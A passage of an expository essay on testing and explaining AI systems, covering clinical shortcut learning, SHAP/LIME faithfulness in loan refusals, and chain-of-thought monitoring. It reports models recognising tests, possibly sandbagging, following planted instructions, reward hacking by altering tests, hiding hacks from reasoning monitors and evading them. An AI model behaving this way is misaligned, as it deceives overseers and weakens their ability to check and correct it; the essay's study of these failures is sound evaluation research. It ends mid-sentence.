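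In this case, data from new sites exposed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may not always do so. If hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable machines could do well at every new site without detecting any disease. The researchers used explanation methods to help identify the networks' shortcuts, which is one reason to doubt that tests can simply replace explanations.

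The Epic sepsis model, a commercial product that warns hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection, seems to have relied on a shortcut of this more persistent kind. According to Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability*, an essay on the ethics of clinical AI, a 2021 investigation found that the model predicted sepsis from signs that doctors already suspected it, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Doctors order such tests in every hospital, so the pattern would hold at new sites too. But a warning is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. To discover this problem, a tester would have to count only the warnings that came before the doctor first suspected sepsis.

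The investigation also found that the model performed worse than the company claimed and that its false alarms caused alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings. Measuring only the model's accuracy would not reveal alert fatigue, because it is a change in how staff behave. Testers would also need to observe how staff respond to warnings after many false alarms.

Testers can measure only the harms they have thought of. OpenAI began developing tests for unwanted communication between AI agents after agents running its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one of the new tests, Astra interacted with a planted message board in 27% of runs but never followed the improper instructions on it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these measurements cover agents that contact other agents working for the same user, although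 it had noticed this behaviour internally. That gap is known, but before the attack, a regulator reading OpenAI's test results would have had no particular reason to ask about message boards.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. This evaluation awareness makes test results a weaker guide to the model's behaviour in ordinary use, even when the tester has chosen the right conditions and the right harm to test for. OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, including those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

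Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought. The testing organisation Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* (2025) that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and in 48% reasoned about how its work would be graded. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere.

Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at its highest. In one of Apollo's main tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But given this awareness and the three days Apollo had for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

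OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported in November 2026 that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), offers as his best guess that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and made less effort. This is possible, as OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when told to. But the groups used different tests, which might explain the disagreement just as well.

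A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always explain its good behaviour. Apollo found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions where it voiced more awareness, but attributed the pattern to differences between the test environments. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of employees' tasks. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that voiced awareness did not produce the improvement, but it does not rule out an effect from awareness that the models never voiced.

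Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in them. The 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly concluded that they were fake, but the Institute does not know whether this was so. It points out that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions, so a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may still cause real harm.

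The 3/*n* rule gives a rough sense of how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure, which would normally put an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. If the model says in half of them that it is being tested, a cautious tester might count only the other 5,000, which doubles the limit to 0.06%. That loss is small, and the tester could make it up by running more trials. But if the model also recognises tests without saying so, the tester cannot tell which trials to count, and the 10,000 passes put no limit on how often the model fails when it believes nobody is testing it.

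Testers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. OpenAI based its simulation on real tasks partly for this reason, then asked another model to pick out the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. That model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra still voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that did the original work.

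## Whether post-hoc explanations are true to the model

DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods to help find shortcuts in their X-ray networks that a test on held-out images had missed. Such explanations are reliable only if they match what produced the model's output, a property called faithfulness. Lenders also need faithful explanations, because US law requires them to give refused applicants the actual reasons. But nobody can read a large neural network's true reasons directly to check an explanation against them, so researchers must look for indirect evidence.

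### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods work

LIME imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single decision. Suppose a lender wants to know why its neural network gave an applicant a low score. The LIME software takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of her application, for example with a slightly higher income or a shorter credit history.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the score.
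3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear regression to the weighted scores.

The regression's coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.02 per thousand euros of income means that, for applications close to hers, another thousand euros raises the score by about 0.02. The user decides how quickly the weights fall with distance and how many copies to make. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that both choices affect the result.

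SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain among several players. The players here are the input features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, such as a typical or an approved applicant. The software starts from the baseline's values, switches the features to the applicant's values one by one, and records how much each switch changes the score. Because the change can depend on which features have already switched, it averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the value for feature *i* as:

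*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and *n* is the number of features. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the other features have the baseline's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*. A model with 20 features has more than 500,000 such sets for each feature, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

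A counterfactual method searches for the closest application that the model would have approved. Someone has to define "closest", for instance by deciding whether €5,000 more income is a smaller change than another year of credit history.

### One refusal with two attributions

Suppose a model approves an applicant only if her income and her credit history are both good. Each application is a pair, income first, with 1 for good and 0 for poor. The model outputs 1 for (1,1) and 0 for every other pair. An applicant with (0,0) asks why the lender refused her. The table shows the outputs needed to calculate her Shapley values with two different baselines.

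| Features switched to her values | Output from baseline (1,1) | Output from baseline (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 0 |
| History only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Two features can be switched in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. Against the baseline (1,1), switching income first changes the output from 1 to 0. If history is switched first, the output is already 0 and switching income changes nothing. Income therefore receives ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −0.5, and history receives −0.5 by the same calculation. Against the baseline (1,0), an applicant with a good income whom the model also refuses, both features receive 0.

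The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it does not help the applicant. She might conclude from a value of −0.5 that a better income would get her halfway to approval, yet improving her income alone changes nothing. She might conclude from two zeros that neither feature mattered. She cannot learn from either attribution that both features must change, because a list with one number per feature cannot show that the changes are needed together.

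LIME has the same limitation. If all four possible applications count equally, the regression gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5. If each changed feature cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the coefficients fall to about 0.09. A counterfactual explanation works better here because the only approved application is (1,1), so the explanation must mention both features.

Supporters of SHAP often cite a theorem that only the Shapley value divides a total in a way that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate *v*(*S*), and that researchers do this in several ways. One version fills in the missing features with values typical of people who match the applicant on the remaining features. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten input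 variables. The other seven still received non-zero attributions. In a discrimination audit, this could make a model that ignores gender appear to use it.

### Image explanations that ignored the model

Much of the early evidence against explanation methods came from tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a faithful map should change if the network does. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should have looked very different from those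 of networks trained on the true labels.

Maps from simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed as the researchers randomised the network, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. The result for Integrated Gradients is perhaps more worrying for anyone who judges maps by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the map now differed from the original in which pixels it marked as counting for or against the prediction.

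These results are eight years old, and later work has qualified them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a newer image model, HiT, and its maps changed considerably, as they should. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, so the map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

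### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same decision, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

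Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in largely opposite orders. The disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

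In a separate study, the researchers showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can disagree and all be correct. A LIME coefficient estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between her score and a baseline score. Almost all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed knew that the numbers were not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most. A loan applicant is in a weaker position because she sees only one list and does not know what it measures, or that another method would have produced a different list.

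### What an attribution cannot establish

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods may predict this no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature receives the attribution it would have had on its own.

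A model that uses only income shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.3 above the baseline. A complete method must give income an attribution of +0.3. That number comes from comparing her with the baseline, whose income may be far from hers, so it would be the same whether a little more income would raise her score, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution and any local behaviour, a sufficiently flexible model exists that has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether more income raises the score. Let *a* be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models in which it does, and *b* the lowest across those in which it does not. Then:

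*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The theorem describes the worst case and does not apply to linear models, for which these methods work. A lender that knows more about its model than the attribution provides might still draw good conclusions.

The experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The networks were small by current standards.

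Their remedy is to query the model directly. For ten features, about 20,000 runs can detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. The method is slow, but it measures exactly what the applicant wants to know, and a credit model can process 20,000 applications with little computation.

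### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, for global rankings of features by importance, and checked the proof by computer. When features carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, no ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable when the lender retrains the model, unless it allows ties. Because training involves chance, one run may produce a model that relies more on income and another an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must then put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking must use the same order for both.

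Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, retraining the model reverses their order about half the time. The researchers propose ranking features by their SHAP values averaged over at least 25 models. This reduces the reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied.

Caraker and colleagues argue that a lender's refusal letter could therefore depend on the random numbers used in training. Their theorem is about overall importance, so it does not directly prove this for individual letters, but the concern seems reasonable. Averaging is a doubtful solution for such a letter, because the lender used one model to refuse the applicant, and an average over 25 models may not reflect how that model reached its result. Averages are better suited to researchers who want to know which features predict default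 in general.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

An engineer looking for a fault wants the most informative explanation available. Bordt and colleagues contrast such cooperative settings with adversarial ones, in which the explainer benefits from a less informative explanation. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to challenge its decision has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

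The bank doesn't have to lie, because it has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues used a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features and found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, all of which can be true. The bank could tell an applicant that more savings would have changed the decision and leave out that being older would have too, and she would find nothing wrong with the explanation if she checked it.

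The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data for the baseline and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The bank can justify almost any of these choices on technical grounds, so a court would struggle to show that the bank had chosen wrongly.

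Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report that developers can also build models that yield misleading explanations. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, they conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who is able to check explanations against the model no longer needs them. To check whether a bank's explanations match its model, for example, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. With the same access, she can compare how the model treats men and women with similar finances, using data that the bank did not select.

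This argument is strong for an examiner but weaker for the applicant, who usually cannot run the model and still needs to know why she was refused. It also does not show that explanation methods are useless to examiners, since an examiner could run SHAP herself, with a baseline she has chosen, to decide which groups to compare. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods, but they care that the examiner, not the bank, designs them.

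### Fixing the baseline

One reply to these criticisms is to agree on a baseline in advance. If a regulator required every lender to compare refused applicants with the same kind of person, lenders could no longer pick the baseline that gave the most convenient answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist for attribution methods, which would at least make such choices visible.

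There are good reasons for a refusal letter to compare the refused applicant with one who only just qualified. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the letter should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, and help her see where she fell short. A comparison with someone far above the threshold would include differences that did not matter. The official commentary on US credit rules gives a similar comparison as one example of an acceptable method.

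Many users instead average over several baselines, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes. In the example with income and credit history, each feature would then receive an attribution of −*q*/2, where *q* is the share of baseline applicants for whom both are good. The attribution would be −0.4 if that share were 80% and −0.1 if it were 20%. A lender that can choose the reference group can therefore still control the attribution.

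A fixed baseline removes the inconsistency between the two attributions in that example, but the applicant still does not learn that she must improve both features. The model approves only applicant (1,1), so a baseline near the threshold gives −0.5 for each feature.

Shanklin and colleagues found a related problem in a procedure, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, that chooses the reasons in refusal letters by selecting the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk when they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more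 than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers have also developed metrics of faithfulness, which a lender could publish with its explanations. Most involve altering the inputs and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when researchers remove the features listed in the explanation, and a larger fall means the explanation rates as more faithful. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when they keep only those features, and here a smaller fall is better.

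Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results. Suppose an approved applicant has (1,1) in the example above, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and an explanation gives her good income as the reason for her approval. Removing her income changes the output from 1 to 0, the best possible result for comprehensiveness. Keeping only her income also changes the output from 1 to 0, the worst possible result for sufficiency. Her income was necessary for approval but not sufficient, and the explanation does not make that distinction.

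Shanklin and colleagues compared eight metrics and concluded that most of the disagreement is of this kind. The metrics test different claims about the model, and the word "faithful" alone does not specify which claim matters. The researchers recommend choosing a metric that suits the explanation's purpose and justifying the choice. On this view, a lender that reported only "92% faithful" would give its regulator very little information.

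Metrics that test explanations by removing features also need a baseline, which is the value that replaces each removed feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for an image network by how quickly the network's confidence fell as they removed the pixels each method rated most important. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether they replaced the pixels with noise, an average colour or something else. They proved that this happens even for linear models, where some methods are optimal if the replacement is zero and others if it is random noise.

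One problem is that an image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output may change more because the image is strange than because information is missing. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. They designed one that balances the two better.

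Some newer results are more favourable to the methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five attribution methods on 100 decisions by a small language model. LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of SHAP consistently beat a random choice of words and a simpler method that removes one word at a time. When the researchers replaced words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on one task fell from 0.66 to 0.58, but the three methods kept their lead. This suggests that comparisons between good and bad methods can be more reliable than the scores.

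*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by changing those features and measuring the effects. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of about 0.26 with the measured effects. For a linear classifier, its estimates of whether a feature raised or lowered the output had a correlation close to zero. An explanation with that weakness could identify debt as important to a loan decision without reliably showing whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

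### Using several methods together

Another reply is to run several methods and trust only what they agree on. If LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual search all identify debt as the reason for a refusal, debt probably played some part. This is a sensible way for an engineer to decide what to check first.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is true to the model when the methods work in similar ways. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered copies of the input, so unrealistic copies could mislead both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make a model easier to work with, but the agreement then comes partly from the training, so a regulator should give it less weight.

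Using several methods also gives a lender more explanations to choose from. The reply is therefore more convincing when an engineer uses the methods to find mistakes than when a lender decides which results an applicant sees. Requiring the lender to disclose all the results would help, though many applicants would find three conflicting lists harder to use than one.

### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

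For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. A lender could replace the model in the example with a scorecard that gives one point for a good income and one for a good credit history, and approves anyone with two points. The scorecard makes the same decisions. The refused applicant can see that she has no points and needs two, which neither of her SHAP attributions showed.

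A readable model guarantees a true account of that model, but another model might have been just as good. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem with retraining is especially severe for Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unneeded features. When two features carry similar information, Lasso may keep one and drop the other. A refused applicant would then learn the real reason, but Lasso might have kept that feature rather than the other by chance. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

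The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin replies that they usually do as well on tabular data with meaningful variables, and some recent evidence supports her. The leading readable alternative is probably the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a sum of separate contributions from each feature. A lender can plot each contribution as a curve and see exactly how much an applicant's income added to her score.

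*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared such a machine with nine other models that predicted heart disease from survey answers. With one set of inputs, it scored 0.8430. Two widely used kinds of boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, and a neural network scored 0.8432. TabICL, the best of the newer models, scored 0.8440. No alternative beat the readable model by more than 0.005, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

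The position is less clear for lending because opaque models have been improving. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a large neural network pretrained to work with tables of data. It predicted defaults better than CatBoost, a strong form of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 datasets. If readable models only match boosted trees, they may now be falling behind. The comparison does not show how large any gap is, because CatBoost is opaque too.

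The advantage of the newer models also varies with the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than two kinds of boosted trees on four of eight medical datasets and lower on the other four. It trailed most on intensive care records, scoring 0.759 on one dataset, where the better of the two tree models scored 0.792.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up well in the heart disease study but remains uncertain for credit. A lender could measure how much predictive performance it would lose with a readable model by training an explainable boosting machine on its own past loans and comparing that model with its neural network on the same held-out borrowers. If the loss were as small as in the heart disease study, the lender would have little reason to rely on post-hoc explanations of the neural network.

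## Whether language models can be explained well enough to judge their safety

A lender may be able to replace an opaque credit model with one that people can read, but no readable model can yet do what a large language model does. To find out why a language model behaved as it did, people can ask it, read the chain of thought it wrote before its answer, or measure its internal activity. The resulting explanation can help in judging the model's safety only if it reflects what produced the behaviour. Researchers can check this best on models whose faults they already know.

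### Asking the model about itself

Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise loan files, and an employee asks the model whether it describes self-employed applicants less favourably. The model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developer has trained it to give helpful and acceptable replies, but nothing in this process ensures that the answer reflects how the model actually produced the earlier summaries.

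Such replies can still be informative. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. The models often confessed when asked directly. Those trained on documents did so more readily, which is unsurprising because they had been trained on descriptions of their own behaviour.

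The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did. A model's account of itself can therefore change a great deal while the fault remains. The models also often admitted to faults they did not have when the researchers altered their internal activity to make them more honest.

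Self-reports may be even less reliable in commercial models. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, points out that companies work much harder on a chatbot's friendly persona than researchers do on a test model. A commercial model may therefore have learned much more thoroughly to say nice things about itself.

If the lender asks its model whether it marks down the self-employed and the answer is yes, that answer is worth checking. The lender can give the model pairs of loan files that differ only in the type of employment and compare the summaries. The lender should probably run the same test if the answer is no, because that answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't mark them down.

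### Why a chain of thought might be faithful

Unlike an explanation that a model gives afterwards, a chain of thought can help to produce the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nanda thinks a model probably has to write down intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability, as a person does in long division. He accepts that the text can still fail to reflect the model's true reasoning.

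OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) suggests another reason in its study of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a software test so that faulty code passes. Writing a plan to cheat helps a model carry it out, because the plan makes cheating a more likely continuation of the text than an honest solution. OpenAI often found such plans stated explicitly in the reasoning of one of its most capable models. Another model, GPT-4o, was very effective at spotting the hacks when it read that reasoning.

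A model can write reasoning that has little influence on its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In such cases the written steps can't have been essential. The paper also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

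### The hint experiments

Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers, as the Brazilian business magazine Exame explains in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

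In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for these answers without mentioning the hints, so someone checking the reasoning for signs of bad motives would have found only faulty arguments.

The low rates may make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. Copying a hinted answer takes no intermediate steps, so the model need not write about it, but a complicated plan might be impossible to carry out without written steps. Exame also reports an objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a model given a hint that a professor favours answer B might write out arguments for B and then choose B partly because of those arguments. For some models, more than half of the explanations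 that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

This is a good objection if the question is whether the text influenced the answer. It is less reassuring to someone who relies on the text to detect problems, because they still never learn about the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" for this reason. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the factor that matters.

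Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and neither mentions what may be the real cause, a tendency to answer yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful in this study, but not entirely faithful.

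### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

A company that runs thousands of AI agents can't have people read all their reasoning, so it uses other models as monitors. Exame reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%.

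With the additional explanation, the monitor would therefore have caught 32 fewer violations out of every 100. OpenAI does not explain why in its system card, or state how many records the comparison included. Plausible justifications may have led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged. The Institute also warns that models from the same family may miss similar problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the Institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

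Despite this result, monitors may still benefit from reading chains of thought. Exame cites other experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A developer can test whether the reasoning helps its own monitor by planting known violations in a set of records and running the monitor on them with and without the reasoning.

### Google's accidental penalty

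Training can unintentionally make a chain of thought less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

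During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone who watched only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

Combining these figures gives a rough estimate. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, from 100 to 126 for a given number of tasks, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in hacking-related vocabulary would then have come from the model using fewer such words about hacks it still mentioned.

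In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors to keep the reasoning useful for detecting misalignment.

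*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin, 2025) describes training models to admit when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. Models with and without this training were later rewarded for following misleading cues. All of them learned to follow the cues, but those trained to admit the influence almost always did. The earlier training had not included these cues, so the habit of admitting influence seems to carry over to some extent. It is less clear that it would carry over to motives that nobody has thought to plant.

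### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

The Google result came from training, but a model might also change its written reasoning deliberately. OpenAI and university researchers measured how well models can do this when told to, for example by asking one to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. OpenAI presents the results as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026).

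The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that tested more than 13 models on more than 14,000 tasks. Most models followed instructions such as avoiding a particular word less than 10% of the time in their reasoning, but between 38% and 69% of the time in their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Models controlled their reasoning less well on harder tasks and in longer chains of reasoning. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised how often they followed the instructions in their reasoning by at most four percentage points.

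These results support reading chains of thought, but they do not apply equally to every company's models. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 36.1%. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. Mowshowitz reads Google's safety report as showing that, when it has a motive, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, though it then does worse on hard tasks. One would expect this drop if the model needs its written reasoning for hard tasks.

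Future models may need to write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. Researchers can study unwritten reasoning only by examining the model's internals.

### Features, probes, circuits and translations

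For every word it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with access to the model can record them exactly, so unlike a self-report they can't be false. But they are hard to interpret, because a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

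A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild a list of activations *x* from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern in the dictionary, called a feature, each *f* is its strength at that moment, and *b* is a constant. Most strengths are zero. Researchers label each feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. When the lender's model reads a loan file, one feature might respond to missed payments and another to self-employment. But the sum only approximates the activations, and a label may be wrong. In a reply to comments on his essay, Nanda warns that features may not quite mean what researchers think, and that their exact strengths may carry information that the labels don't include.

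A probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a formula that separates them:

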